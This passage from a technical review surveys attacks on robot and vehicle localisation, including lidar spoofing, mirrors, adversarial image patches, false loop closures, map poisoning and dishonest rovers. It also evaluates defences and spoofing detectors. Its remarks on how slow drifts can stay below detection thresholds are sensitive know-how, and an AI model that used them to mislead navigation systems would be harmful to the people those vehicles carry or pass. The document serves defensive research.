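Scan matching is normally hard to disrupt where walls and corners face many directions. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a more coherent attack can succeed there. Its false points favour one direction of motion and change between scans, so the errors accumulate instead of averaging out.

In simulations from 100 positions along each of three routes on a university campus, the attack had an average success rate of 87.2 percent, compared with 22.8 percent for a fixed false wall. An attack counted as successful if the average pose error reached 3 metres. KISS-ICP uses only lidar, but the other two systems tested, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, also use an inertial unit. These two rely on scan matching to correct inertial drift, so a false match that passes their checks can move the estimate in the wrong direction.

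The researchers then tested the attack indoors with a real lidar, and it succeeded against all three systems in nearly 100 percent of runs. For each recorded dataset, they ran the software 100 times with different random starting values. These repeated runs show that the result did not depend on chance within the software, but they are weak evidence of how often the attack would work in another building or on another drive.

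Both attacks depend on the lidar's design. Some newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable signature, which helps them reject light from another source. Nagata and colleagues recommend such lidars as a defence against both.

This protection does not cover reflections of the lidar's own pulses, which carry the correct signature. A mirror can make a real object appear somewhere else, as glass façades sometimes do by accident. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorDrift*, used this effect outdoors against a lidar with pulse signatures and measured errors of 3.5 to 6.0 metres. They tested only one course, with an electric wheelchair, and in simulation the effect weakened with distance.

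A mirror both hides real points and creates false ones, so the researchers simulated the two effects separately:

| System | No interference | Missing points only | False points only |
|---|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 0.06 m | 0.19 m | 3.26 m |
| FAST-LIO2 | 0.20 m | 0.24 m | 2.24 m |
| GLIM | 0.21 m | 0.13 m | 2.29 m |

Almost all of the error came from the false points. Missing points did much more harm in the real SLAMSpoof test, probably because that attack targeted places where few other points constrained the pose.

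### Checking lidar motion against inertial motion

False laser points do not affect an inertial unit or wheel sensors. ISD-SLAM, the defence that Nagata and colleagues published with D-SLAMSpoof, uses this to check the lidar. It compares the motion estimated by SLAM with dead reckoning from the other sensors and computes

D = w × direction error + (1 − w) × speed error

The weight w sets the balance between the two errors. The defence then works in four steps:

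1. If D exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm.
2. It discards the SLAM pose and continues by dead reckoning.
3. When the attack ends, it restarts SLAM to clear the accumulated error.
4. It joins the new path to the old one by adding the motion since the restart to the estimated pose at the restart.

The restart is necessary because D compares motion, not position. After an attack, SLAM can measure motion correctly again while its position estimate is still several metres off.

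Joining the path from before the alarm to the path after the restart can introduce an error. Suppose the alarm comes at 40 metres along a straight path, the system estimates that the vehicle covers 12 metres before the restart, and SLAM then measures another 5 metres. The system places the vehicle at 57 metres. If the vehicle covered only 10 metres during the gap, every later position is 2 metres too far forward until an absolute measurement corrects it. In the tested version, the estimate for the gap assumes constant velocity, so braking or turning would cause this kind of error. Any error that built up before the alarm also remains.

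In simulation, the detector had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.97, meaning that 96 percent of its alarms were correct and it detected 97 percent of attacks. Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test data. If half the test cases were attacks, the detector raised a false alarm in about 4 percent of cases without an attack. If only one case in a thousand were an attack, about 98 percent of the same detector's alarms would be false.

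Nagata and colleagues tuned the weight and threshold on one set of simulated routes and tested them on two others without further adjustment. This is some evidence that the settings carry over to a new route, but the attacks were of the same type throughout. The settings may carry over less well to a different vehicle or speed. If wheel sensors overestimate speed by 2 percent, the error is 0.04 metres per second for a robot travelling at 2 metres per second, but 0.5 metres per second for a car travelling at 25. A threshold suited to the robot could cause constant false alarms in the car. Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the weights is still difficult when the route is unknown.

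The detector may also miss slow attacks. A false sideways motion of 0.05 metres per second could stay below the threshold, yet it would use up the margin on a highway lane in 15 seconds. The published tests show that ISD-SLAM limits sudden errors, but they don't show that it stops an attacker who keeps D low. Wheel slip on wet grass could also make the system discard a correct lidar pose and rely on wheel odometry instead.

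An earlier defence by some of the same researchers looked for false pulses in the lidar's raw signal, which most commercial lidars do not provide. ISD-SLAM needs only standard sensors, so it is easier to install on existing vehicles.

### Altered images and lost tracking

Camera attacks change the image itself or place a pattern in the scene. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed the images given to GCN-SLAM, which uses a neural network to find feature points and the classical ORB-SLAM2 software to compute poses from them. They had no access to the network's internals, so they used an unrelated image classifier to calculate small changes to the pixels. These changes spread the detected features to different positions from frame to frame, which produced more false matches.

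The table shows the results on five indoor recordings with every colour image altered at moderate strength. An untracked frame is one for which the system returned no pose.

| Recording | Untracked frames: clean | Untracked frames: altered | Error: clean | Error: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning around a room | 0% | 75.8% | 0.21 m | 0.39 m |
| Floor | 14.0% | 26.8% | 0.33 m | 0.47 m |
| One desk | 0% | 0% | 0.02 m | 0.04 m |
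| Two desks | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.04 m | 0.07 m |
| Whole room | 0% | 38.5% | 0.16 m | 0.63 m |

The single-desk recording had no untracked frames even at the highest strength, probably because the camera moved only slightly among many distinct objects. On the two-desk recording, the highest strength left 96 percent of frames untracked. The researchers used the last known pose for each untracked frame when calculating error, so the results combine drift with lost tracking.

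Altering the depth images, which give the distance to each point, did even more harm. The system then failed to estimate any poses.

Altered colour images also disrupted DXSLAM, which uses a different learned feature detector. On the recording of a camera turning around a room, DXSLAM failed to track 98.5 percent of the altered frames, compared with 9.3 percent of the unaltered ones. On two of the other recordings, it failed to track more than half the frames even without alteration, so those results are harder to interpret.

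Gkeka and colleagues compared the altered images with clean ones, but not with images containing equally strong random noise, so some of the damage may come from general sensitivity to noise, which also makes ORB-SLAM2 fail on ordinary images. The attacker must be able to alter the images after they leave the camera and before they reach the SLAM software. An attacker who can only change the scene in front of the camera has a harder task.

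### Why one bad frame rarely causes lasting drift

In odometry, one altered image affects only the two motion estimates that use it. A position error of 1 centimetre shifts the rest of the path by 1 centimetre, and the error does not grow unless the heading is also wrong. SLAM can often correct this error by matching later images to keyframes stored before the altered image.

To cause lasting drift, an attacker must produce errors that are consistently in the same direction. A pattern placed in the scene must also work from many viewpoints, because its apparent size and shape change as the camera moves.

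Errors can also appear well after the images that caused them. In one of Gkeka and colleagues' tests on the whole-room recording, altering 39 percent of the images caused nearly as much error as altering all of them (0.61 and 0.63 metres). The error rose sharply only after several groups of altered images, so a detector that examines only the current image could miss the cause.

Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, studied how a printed pattern, or patch, affects the whole paths estimated by TartanVO, a learned odometry system. They designed one patch to increase the accumulated error on many routes, then tested it on other routes and on a simulated drone that steered by TartanVO's estimates. The table converts their percentages into metres.

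| Test | Distance | Error without patch | Error with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated city | 10 m | 2.6 m | 6.1 m |
| Simulated drone steering by the estimate | 45 m | 29 m | 32 m |
| Recordings from a real drone | 1.56 m | 0.23 m | 0.30 m |

Random patterns and scrambled versions of the patch did not increase the error, so the effect came from the specific pattern, not just from its colours or from covering part of the view. But the large increase in error in the simulated city required a patch that filled 22 percent of the image on average. When the patch filled 7.5 percent, the error was only 1.2 times the normal level.

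In the steering test, which is the closest to real use, the patch increased the error by only 12 percent. TartanVO was already off by 29 metres after 45 metres of travel, so the test is weak evidence about drones with accurate odometry. TartanVO also has no map or loop closure to correct the drift. In the real recordings, software inserted the patch into the images according to the measured position and lighting of a screen. This is more realistic than altering every pixel freely, but it does not test a printed patch in changing light.

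Classical methods are vulnerable to patches too. *DAP*, by Zhang and Mori, reports that feature-based odometry deviated seriously in simulation when a changing pattern appeared in front of the camera. *Adversary is on the Road*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, describes a less noticeable patch that alters the position estimates of visual SLAM.

There is little evidence on how deliberate interference affects current learned systems. GCN-SLAM and TartanVO date from 2019 and 2020, before DROID-SLAM, DPVO and the networks that predict geometry directly. The 2026 tests by Hefny and colleagues covered newer systems, but used weather, camera and video faults rather than images designed to cause the largest error. The newer systems' confidence weights might reduce a patch's influence, or a patch might receive high confidence and do more damage. Results from the older systems cannot show which is more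 likely.

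## False matches and corrupted maps

A vehicle usually gets out of fog or interference within minutes. But if it is building a map at the time, any resulting error can stay in the map and affect every vehicle that uses it later.

Suppose a robot drives 40 metres down a corridor in four legs of 10 metres, with perfect odometry. The far end looks like the near end, so a false loop closure places the robot back at its start. If the four odometry readings and the loop closure have equal weight, least squares shortens every leg from 10 metres to 2 and puts the robot 8 metres from its start. A door 30 metres along the corridor then appears 6 metres along it on the map.

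A later vehicle would probably notice a distortion this large, because its own odometry would disagree with the map. A map that is 2 percent too short is harder to detect. It differs from the odometry by only 2 centimetres per metre, which can pass the gate at every step, yet after 500 metres the position is wrong by 10 metres. When several robots share a map, one false loop closure can corrupt localisation for all of them, according to *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), which describes a mapping system for teams of robots.

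### How errors enter a map

The most common cause of false matches is probably perceptual aliasing, where two places look alike. Lajoie, Hu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models* that these matches tend to come in groups. A robot driving down one of two identical corridors matches image after image to the other, and all these matches are consistent with one another. Narrow pipes cause similar trouble because they have few features and repetitive textures, as Fei, Tian and colleagues (2025) note in *Bag-of-Word-Groups (BoWG)*.

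Neural networks have greatly improved place recognition, but *Visual Loop Closure Detection Through Deep Graph Consensus* (2025) notes that this success has not carried over to robust loop closure. Candidate matches still need a slow geometric check, and two different corridors with the same shape can pass it.

Maps also become inaccurate when the surroundings change. If lorries are parked along a street during the survey, the map will still show them as walls after they leave. Nagata and colleagues note that reflections from mirrors and glass can also leave false structures in the map.

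An attacker can also corrupt a map deliberately by interfering with the survey. Nagata and colleagues cite an experiment by Fukunaga and colleagues in which false laser points corrupted the map and made later localisation less accurate. The error was mainly in height, which matters less to a car than a sideways error, and the attacker had to reach the vehicle while it was mapping. Or an intruder could alter a stored map directly. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) calls this map poisoning and warns that the damage outlasts the intrusion and can spread to other robots through shared map stores.

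### Consensus sampling

Most defences work by finding measurements that agree with one another. If ten measurements of one position on a line are −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 10 metres, least squares gives their mean, 1.0 metre, which is far from all ten.

Random sample consensus, or RANSAC, picks one of the ten measurements at random and counts how many lie within, say, 1 metre of it. The count is nine if the pick is near zero, but only one, the pick itself, if it is the measurement at 10 metres. After several picks, RANSAC keeps the largest group and averages it, which gives 0 metres.

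Aligning two lidar clouds takes at least three correct point matches. RANSAC looks for them by drawing random samples of three matches. If half the matches are wrong, about one sample in eight contains only correct matches, and 35 samples give a 99 percent chance of drawing at least one such sample. If 90 percent are wrong, reaching the same chance takes about 4,600 samples. In *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception* (2019), Yang, Antonante and colleagues tested a harder problem, fitting points to a three-dimensional model of a car, where each sample needed 12 matches. RANSAC failed once half the matches were wrong, even with up to 10,000 samples.

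RANSAC does not scale to full SLAM problems, according to *Advances in Inference and Representation for Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2021), because a whole map has hundreds of unknown poses and a sample would almost never be free of false matches. RANSAC is still useful for checking a single loop closure before the system adds it to the graph.

### Bounded losses

Another approach keeps every measurement but limits the harm that each can do. Least squares charges each measurement the square of its residual r. The truncated loss stops charging more once the residual reaches a limit c:

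squared loss = r²

truncated loss = min(r², c²)

With c set to 1 metre, the ten measurements give these totals:

| Estimate | Total squared loss | Total truncated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 100.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 m | 90.1 | 9.3 |
| 10 m | 900.1 | 9.0 |

The squared loss is lowest at 1 metre and the truncated loss at 0.

The Huber loss grows with the square of small residuals and in proportion to large ones. With the same 1-metre limit, it gives 0.11 metres. It is easier to minimise than the truncated loss, but even very distant measurements still shift the estimate. *CLIPPER* (2024) notes that the Huber loss often fails even when fewer than half the measurements are wrong.

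Truncation makes the minimum harder to find. In the example, the truncated loss also has a small dip around 10 metres, so a solver that starts at 9.5 metres and only moves downhill will stop at 10. SLAM solvers usually start from the odometry, so enough drift can lead them into the wrong dip.

### Switches and gradual reweighting

Switchable constraints, which Sünderhauf and Protzel introduced, give each loop closure a switch s that the solver adjusts along with the poses. In simplified form, the loop closure then costs

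s × r² + (1 − s) × c²

Setting s to 1 keeps the loop closure, and setting it to 0 removes it but adds a fixed penalty of c². If the estimate is 0 metres, the measurement is 10 metres and c is 1, keeping the measurement adds 100 to the total error and removing it adds 1. Lajoie and colleagues show that this is exactly the truncated loss when the switch s can only be 0 or 1. Sünderhauf and Protzel allowed values in between so that an ordinary solver could handle the problem.

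Lajoie and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid containing groups of mutually consistent false loop closures. The method's error grew quickly once more than about 30 percent of the loop closures were false. Their own method adds a reward when neighbouring switches have the same setting, so the solver tends to keep or remove a run of similar loop closures together. It removed every false loop closure in all their tests, in which up to 50 percent of the loop closures were false. RRR, an older method that looks for groups of consistent loop closures, was slightly more accurate in the simulation.

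They also added 20 grouped false loop closures to real recordings. On one recording, switchable constraints did no better than odometry alone, while the new method's error was 34 times lower. A competing method's error on that recording varied by a factor of 28 depending on the setting of one parameter.

These tests processed each recording as a whole, but a moving robot has to decide as it goes. *TACO* (2026) checks each new loop closure against those already accepted, then periodically uses switchable constraints to remove any that it accepted by mistake. When up to 50 percent of loop closures were false, it succeeded in more than 90 percent of two-dimensional tests and 83 percent of three-dimensional ones. It took about 45 milliseconds on average in two dimensions and 100 milliseconds in three.

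Graduated non-convexity, or GNC, reduces the dependence on a good starting point. It begins with a smooth loss that has a single dip and gradually turns it into the truncated loss:

1. Give every measurement the same weight and solve the least-squares problem.
2. Calculate a new weight for each measurement from its residual and the current loss.
3. Solve again with the new weights.
4. Move the loss a little closer to the truncated one, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result settles.

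For the ten measurements, the first solution is 1.0 metre. Yang and colleagues' formula then gives the measurement at 10 metres about 1/28 the weight of a measurement at 0, so the next solution is 0.05 metres. The third reweighting sets the distant measurement's weight to zero.

Yang and colleagues added random false loop closures to two standard pose graphs, which are factor graphs whose only unknowns are poses. On one graph, GNC lost almost no accuracy when up to 40 percent of the loop closures were false, and its results were still acceptable at 70 to 80 percent. On the other, it still worked at 90 percent. Yang and colleagues do not guarantee that GNC finds the best solution. They also left the odometry intact, so the solver had a reliable chain of measurements to compare with the loop closures.

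### Solvers that certify their own solution

Even with fixed weights, a pose graph's cost function can have several local minima because rotations make the problem non-convex. A certifying solver can prove that it has found the lowest one. As *Following a Unique Path* (2026) describes, such a solver typically finds a candidate quickly with an ordinary local method and then checks whether it is the global minimum.

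The check uses an easier version of the problem with some constraints removed. Removing constraints can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. If the candidate has an objective value of 4.0 and the easier problem's minimum is also 4.0, no better solution exists. If the easier problem's minimum is 3.0, the check is inconclusive, and the solver must keep searching or return the candidate without a certificate.

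In *Implementing Robust M-Estimators with Certifiable Factor Graph Optimization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a certifying solver for the weighted least-squares problem at each step of GNC. To test it, they made 10, 20 or 30 percent of the loop closures false at random. On a pose graph, their method starting from random poses was about as accurate as an ordinary solver starting from good odometry, and its results varied less. When the solvers also had to estimate landmark positions, their method was more accurate in every condition, though it was also slower.

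The certificate covers each weighted problem but not the weights, so GNC can still discard the wrong loop closures. Some solvers relax the whole robust problem, including the choice of which loop closures to keep. *Advances in Global Solvers for 3D Vision* (2026) includes Lajoie and colleagues' method among these solvers. Their implementation was slow, and they tested it only on fairly small two-dimensional maps.

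### When the wrong measurements agree

Suppose four of the ten measurements are at 0 metres, the true position, and six are at 10 metres. The truncated loss is 6 at the true position and 4 at the false one, so the robust estimate is 10 metres. RANSAC finds the group of six. GNC starts at 6 metres, moves to 8, and then to 10. A solver that certified the whole problem would correctly certify 10 metres as the best fit to the data.

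Robust methods depend on the correct measurements forming the largest consistent group, which can be less than half of the data. If the six wrong measurements were at 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 metres, the four correct ones would still form the largest group, and the estimate would be 0. This is how GNC can tolerate 80 percent random false loop closures. But if three measurements were correct, four wrong ones agreed on 10 metres and three were scattered, the estimate would be 10 metres, based on only 40 percent of the data.

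Both attackers and ordinary surroundings can break this condition. *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (Carlone, 2022) gives the example of a large moving object in front of a camera. If most of the tracked points lie on a passing bus, the largest consistent group describes the camera's motion relative to the bus. Repeated objects cause a similar problem in maps made of recognised objects. In a room full of identical chairs, a method that keeps only one consistent set per type of object would probably discard most of the correct data, according to *SLAM with Objects using a Nonparametric Pose Graph* (2017).

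For such cases, Carlone proposes returning a short list of estimates, at least one of which is close to the truth with high probability. In the example, the list would contain 0 and 10 metres. The vehicle then needs other evidence, such as odometry or a satellite fix, to choose between them, and that evidence must not share the same error. A later section on controllers covers a similar limit on how many attacked sensors a moving vehicle can tolerate.

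### Attacks on place recognition

A learned place-recognition network converts an image into a long list of numbers, called a descriptor, and looks for the stored image whose descriptor is most similar. In *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025) made small changes to street images to push their descriptors away from that of the correct match. They calculated the changes using one network, MixVPR, and tested the altered images on three others. A match counted as correct if it was within 3 metres of the true place.

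| Network | Correct matches: clean | Correct matches: altered | Mean error: clean | Mean error: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixVPR | 86.2% | 24.5% | 2.9 m | 353.5 m |
| SALAD | 84.8% | 67.9% | 1.8 m | 2.4 m |
| AP-GeM | 71.1% | 60.2% | 50.8 m | 118.0 m |
| NetVLAD | 68.0% | 45.6% | 103.6 m | 338.6 m |

The attack did the most damage to the network it was designed for. SALAD also lost 17 percentage points, but its mean error rose by only 0.6 metres, so most of its new mistakes must have been matches to places close to the right one. Malone and colleagues calculated the changes using the true locations, which a real attacker might not know, so the figures for MixVPR are closer to a worst case.

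In separate tests, the researchers altered the descriptors directly, which requires access to the robot's software. Random values did little harm, but values copied from the stored descriptors of other places did much more, especially in an office, where repetitive corridors already looked alike.

They then simulated an attack detector that caught 75 percent of attacks and raised false alarms on 25 percent of normal images. The robot ignored the matches the detector flagged and could change speed, which in this scenario affected how often attacks occurred. With SALAD in the office, the mean error fell from 0.60 to 0.25 metres, but the maximum stayed at 35.3 metres. Even a detector that caught 95 percent of attacks only reduced the maximum to 32.5 metres. The maximum matters more than the mean for a map, because one bad match is enough to corrupt it.

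These tests cover only place recognition. In a full SLAM system, a geometric check and a robust solver would reject many of the false matches, but can't be relied on to reject them all. Malone and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which a textured patch caused false loop closures in ORB-SLAM and distorted its map.

### False data from other robots

Robots that map an area together exchange loop closures and observations of one another. This saves time but gives attackers more ways to interfere, as *When Simultaneous Localization and Mapping Meets Wireless Communications* (2026) points out.

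Current systems use the robust methods above. According to *Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments* (2026), Swarm-SLAM uses GNC, while DOOR-SLAM uses pairwise consistency maximisation (PCM). PCM checks two loop closures between the same pair of robots by tracing a round trip. It crosses from the first robot's path to the second's through one loop closure, follows the second robot's odometry to the other loop closure, crosses back, and returns to the start along the first robot's odometry. If the round trip does not end where it began, the two loop closures conflict. PCM keeps the largest set of loop closures in which no two conflict.

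Both methods were built to handle accidental errors. Holden, Dayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface*, studied rovers that report a false path, for example to hide a trip into a restricted zone. In their example, one rover supplies four false measurements that agree with one another, and two honest rovers supply two observations that contradict them. A robust solver accepts the false path because it penalises rejecting the two true observations less than rejecting the four false measurements. A dishonest rover can supply as many consistent false measurements as it needs to outweigh the true observations.

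Their alternative judges whole rovers instead of single measurements. For every possible group, it compares the rovers' observations of one another with the paths they report, and calculates two probabilities:

score = log(p inside) − log(p across)

Here p inside is the probability, if all the rovers were honest, of disagreements among the group's members at least as large as those observed, and p across is the same probability for observations between members and outsiders. The score is high when a group agrees internally and conflicts with everyone else. The method treats the highest-scoring group as honest, discards everything the other rovers reported, and reconstructs those rovers' paths from the group's observations.

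In simulations with five rovers, the methods rejected these shares of the false measurements:

| Method | What rovers observe of each other | One false rover | Two colluding rovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whole rovers | Distance and direction | 91% | 89% |
| Judging whole rovers | Direction only | 83% | 65% |
| GNC | Distance and direction | 7% | 4% |
| PCM | Distance, direction and orientation | 6% | 5% |

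PCM does badly partly because it assumes each rover's reported path is correct and rejects the observations that contradict it. Holden and colleagues also used recorded paths of three real rovers, with simulated observations and a false path for one rover. Only their method clearly showed that this rover had entered the restricted zone.

The new method still relies on a majority, but of rovers instead of measurements. Two colluding rovers agree with each other as well as three honest ones do, and the observations between the two groups are the same whichever group the method trusts. The score alone therefore can't reliably distinguish them, and Holden and colleagues assume that at least one rover is false and that no more than half are. Every simulated team contained a false rover, so the results don't show how often the method would wrongly flag a rover in an honest team. The number of possible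 groups doubles with each additional rover, from 32 for five rovers to more than a million for twenty.

The method works after the event, on complete records, and requires knowing which rover supplied each measurement. An operator can also repair a shared map that keeps this information, by deleting one robot's factors and solving the graph again. If the system has merged all the robots' points into a single cloud, the operator may have to survey the area again.

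## Detecting that a position estimate is wrong

Robust solvers limit the damage from bad measurements, but some errors still reach the position estimate. The vehicle has to detect these errors without knowing its true position, so detectors check for disagreement, either between a measurement and the filter's prediction or between sensors that should agree. They miss any error that causes no disagreement, even a large one.

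### Testing one measurement

The chi-squared test scales the innovation ν by its expected variance, which for independent errors is

S = predicted variance + measurement variance

Dividing ν by √S gives a number with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With Gaussian noise, its square follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. If the measurement has m components, S becomes a matrix, and multiplying ν by the inverse square root of S gives m independent numbers of this kind. The sum of their squares is

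q = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

and it follows the chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. The designer chooses a false-alarm rate and looks up the matching threshold. For a rate of 0.1 percent, the threshold is 10.8 for one component and 13.8 for two.

An error of b metres in a one-component measurement shifts the innovation by b, so q follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution with parameter b²/S. Detection therefore depends on the size of the error relative to √S. In the earlier Kalman example, √S is 0.22 metres. A sudden error of 2 metres is 8.9 standard deviations, which the test practically always detects. The test detects a sudden error of 0.3 metres only about 3 percent of the time.

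### Why a slow bias can pass every test

Now suppose the sensor's error grows by r metres with each measurement. The filter adopts a share K of each innovation, so the next innovation contains the rest plus the new growth:

next innovation = (1 − K) × last innovation + r

If a sensor's error grows by r per measurement, the average innovation settles at r/K, where K is the filter gain. With the example's gain of 0.8 and an error that grows by 5 centimetres per measurement, the average innovation is 6 centimetres, or 0.28 standard deviations. After 20 measurements, the sensor is off by 1 metre and the estimate by almost as much. The chance that at least one of the 20 innovations exceeded a three-standard-deviation gate is about 7 percent, compared with 5 percent for a healthy sensor.

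The bias is easier to detect if the filter has more accurate motion data. With wheel sensors accurate to about 1 centimetre per step, the gain falls to 0.1 and √S to 0.11 metres. The same bias then pushes the average innovation past the gate after ten measurements, when the estimate is only about 0.17 metres off.

*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) derives a similar limit for drones. The estimation error and the false offset limit the size of the innovation, so small offsets can remain statistically acceptable. *Anomaly Detection and Secure Position Estimation Against GPS Spoofing Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests with a driving simulator and recorded data in which some false GPS positions passed the chi-squared test and took the vehicle off the road.

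### Accumulating evidence over time

A simple remedy is to sum q over several measurements. For N one-component measurements, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (2025) uses such a sum to detect spoofing from a stationary receiver's clock drift.

Squaring an innovation discards its sign, which helps to reveal an error that keeps growing in one direction. If the error in the example grows by 20 centimetres per measurement, the average innovation is 1.1 standard deviations. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a test on the sum of ten squared innovations detects this drift about 19 percent of the time, while a test on the plain sum of the innovations detects it about 60 percent of the time. The squared test is still useful for errors that change direction, because their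 innovations would cancel out in a plain sum.

A fixed window also has to be the right length. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this choice by keeping the same kind of running total as the lane-marking defence LD3, here of the standardised innovations z:

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

The allowance is k, and the alarm sounds when C exceeds a threshold h. A second total with the signs reversed detects errors in the other direction. *A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (2026) gives the delay without noise as h/(z − k), rounded down, plus one measurement. If z is no larger than k, the total never grows and the alarm never sounds. The table applies this formula to the example, with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

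| Growth in error per measurement | Average innovation | Measurements until alarm | Sensor error at alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 1.68 standard deviations | 5 | 1.5 m |
| 0.20 m | 1.12 standard deviations | 9 | 1.8 m |
| 0.10 m | 0.56 standard deviations | 85 | 8.5 m |
| 0.05 m | 0.28 standard deviations | No alarm | – |

A three-standard-deviation gate would take 33 measurements on average to reject one affected by the 0.20-metre drift, so accumulation is a large improvement. But in every row of the table, the error exceeds the 0.735-metre highway margin before the alarm.

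Lowering k to 0.14 would make the slowest drift detectable, but with h still at 5, noise alone would trigger an alarm about every 75 measurements instead of every 940. Raising h to about 12 would restore the old false-alarm rate, but the alarm would then come after nearly 90 measurements, when the sensor is 4.4 metres off. For any setting, some drifts are slow enough to cause a harmful error before the test can distinguish them from noise.

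### How many false alarms an hour

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent sounds low, but a detector that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 tests an hour:

36,000 × 0.001 = 36 false alarms an hour

A car that braked at every false alarm would be unusable, and probably dangerous to the traffic behind it. To have only one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the rate must fall to one in 36 million tests. With Gaussian noise, that raises the threshold from 3.3 to 5.6 standard deviations, so in the example the smallest innovation that triggers an alarm grows from 0.74 to 1.24 metres. Real position errors are often worse than this calculation assumes, because reflections produce large errors more often than a Gaussian distribution predicts.

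Requiring three alarms in a row reduces false alarms but, at ten tests per second, delays detection by 0.2 seconds. If the tests were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from one in a thousand tests to one in a billion, or one false alarm in about 28,000 hours. The actual reduction can be smaller, because a reflected satellite signal can distort many successive measurements in the same way and make all three tests fail together.

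Low false-alarm rates are also hard to demonstrate. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent tests, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its true rate is about 3/n. Showing that a system averages less than one false alarm per 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 hours of fault-free driving with no alarms.

### Comparing independent sensors

Cross-checks use a sensor that the suspected fault cannot affect. Inertial units are a common choice for checking GNSS because a false satellite signal does not change what an accelerometer measures. ISD-SLAM similarly compares motion estimated from lidar with dead reckoning. One baseline detector in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* raises an alarm if the position derived from mobile base station and Wi-Fi signals is too far from the GNSS position. The paper scores detectors by their detection rate,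 their delay and the error of the position they recover. The position error matters because a moving vehicle still needs a position after the alarm.

The reference sensor's accuracy limits what a check against GNSS can detect. If a car's wheel sensors overestimate distance by 1 percent, they disagree with a correct GNSS receiver by 0.2 metres per second at a speed of 20 metres per second. A forward drift in the GNSS position slower than that looks like a normal wheel error. At the same speed, a heading error of one degree can hide a sideways drift of up to 0.35 metres per second.

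Agreement between sensors is weak evidence that a position estimate is correct if the sensors share a cause of error. Suppose a lidar and a camera both locate a car by matching their data to the same map, and the map shows one street a metre too far east. Both sensors then place the car a metre too far east on that street, and their estimates nearly agree. A wrong clock can cause the same problem, as can a moving lift cabin that both sensors treat as stationary.

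A check can fail even with independent sensors if it compares a sensor with an estimate that already includes that sensor's error. If GNSS has drifted by 2 metres and pulled the fused position 1.9 metres off, the two differ by only 0.1 metres. A dead-reckoned position that excludes GNSS would differ from the GNSS position by nearly the full 2 metres, plus its own drift. Similarly, a filter that estimates the inertial bias from false GNSS positions will adjust the inertial data to fit them. Running a second filter without the suspect sensor avoids both problems, but its uncertainty grows with time, so the alarm threshold must grow too.

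A low false-alarm rate does not show whether a check detects attacks. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey of defences for smartphones, describes a study that compared average inertial and GNSS measurements and reported few false alarms, but the researchers had not tested the method on any data with spoofing.

### Learned spoofing detectors

A learned detector replaces hand-set rules with a network trained on labelled examples of normal and spoofed driving. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, built one for slow drifts. It works in five steps:

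1. It calculates the car's movement between two successive GNSS positions and subtracts the movement implied by the onboard speed and heading.
2. It scales the difference by its normal variability, much as the chi-squared test does.
3. It calculates how fast this scaled difference is changing, and how fast that change is itself changing.
4. Three small recurrent networks process these three quantities over the last ten observations, together with other information such as signal quality. They are "liquid" networks, in which the input affects how quickly the network forgets earlier observations.
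5. The system combines their outputs into a probability of spoofing at the latest moment and raises an alarm at 0.5 or above.

The recordings come from *GPS-IDS* (2024), an earlier detector whose developers drove a real vehicle with and without GPS spoofing. Sabir and colleagues trained their network on 21 continuous segments of Dataset 1, used five more to choose the best version, and tested it on another three. They labelled each ten-observation window by its last observation and gave errors on the rarer spoofed windows more weight in training.

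They report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Test data | F1 | Normal windows with a false alarm | Spoofed windows missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1, held-out segments | 0.954 | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| Dataset 3, one continuous drive | 0.978 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Dataset 2, a different location | 0.837 | 12.6% | 0.1% |

The F1 score of 0.978 comes from a single drive with 636 observations and two attacks, which the detector flagged four and three observations after they began. F1 is calculated over windows rather than attacks, so it can be high even when detection is slow. If an attack covers 1,000 windows and the alarm starts 50 windows late, recall is still 95 percent. At one test per second, the false-alarm rate of 0.9 percent on Dataset 1 would mean about 31 false alarms an hour, although many would be clustered because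 neighbouring windows share most of their data.

The unusual network design contributed little to these scores. A standard convolutional network scored 0.948 on Dataset 1 and outperformed the unusual design at the new location, scoring 0.878. When Sabir and colleagues removed the scaled differences and their rates of change, leaving only the supporting information, the score on Dataset 1 was still 0.928.

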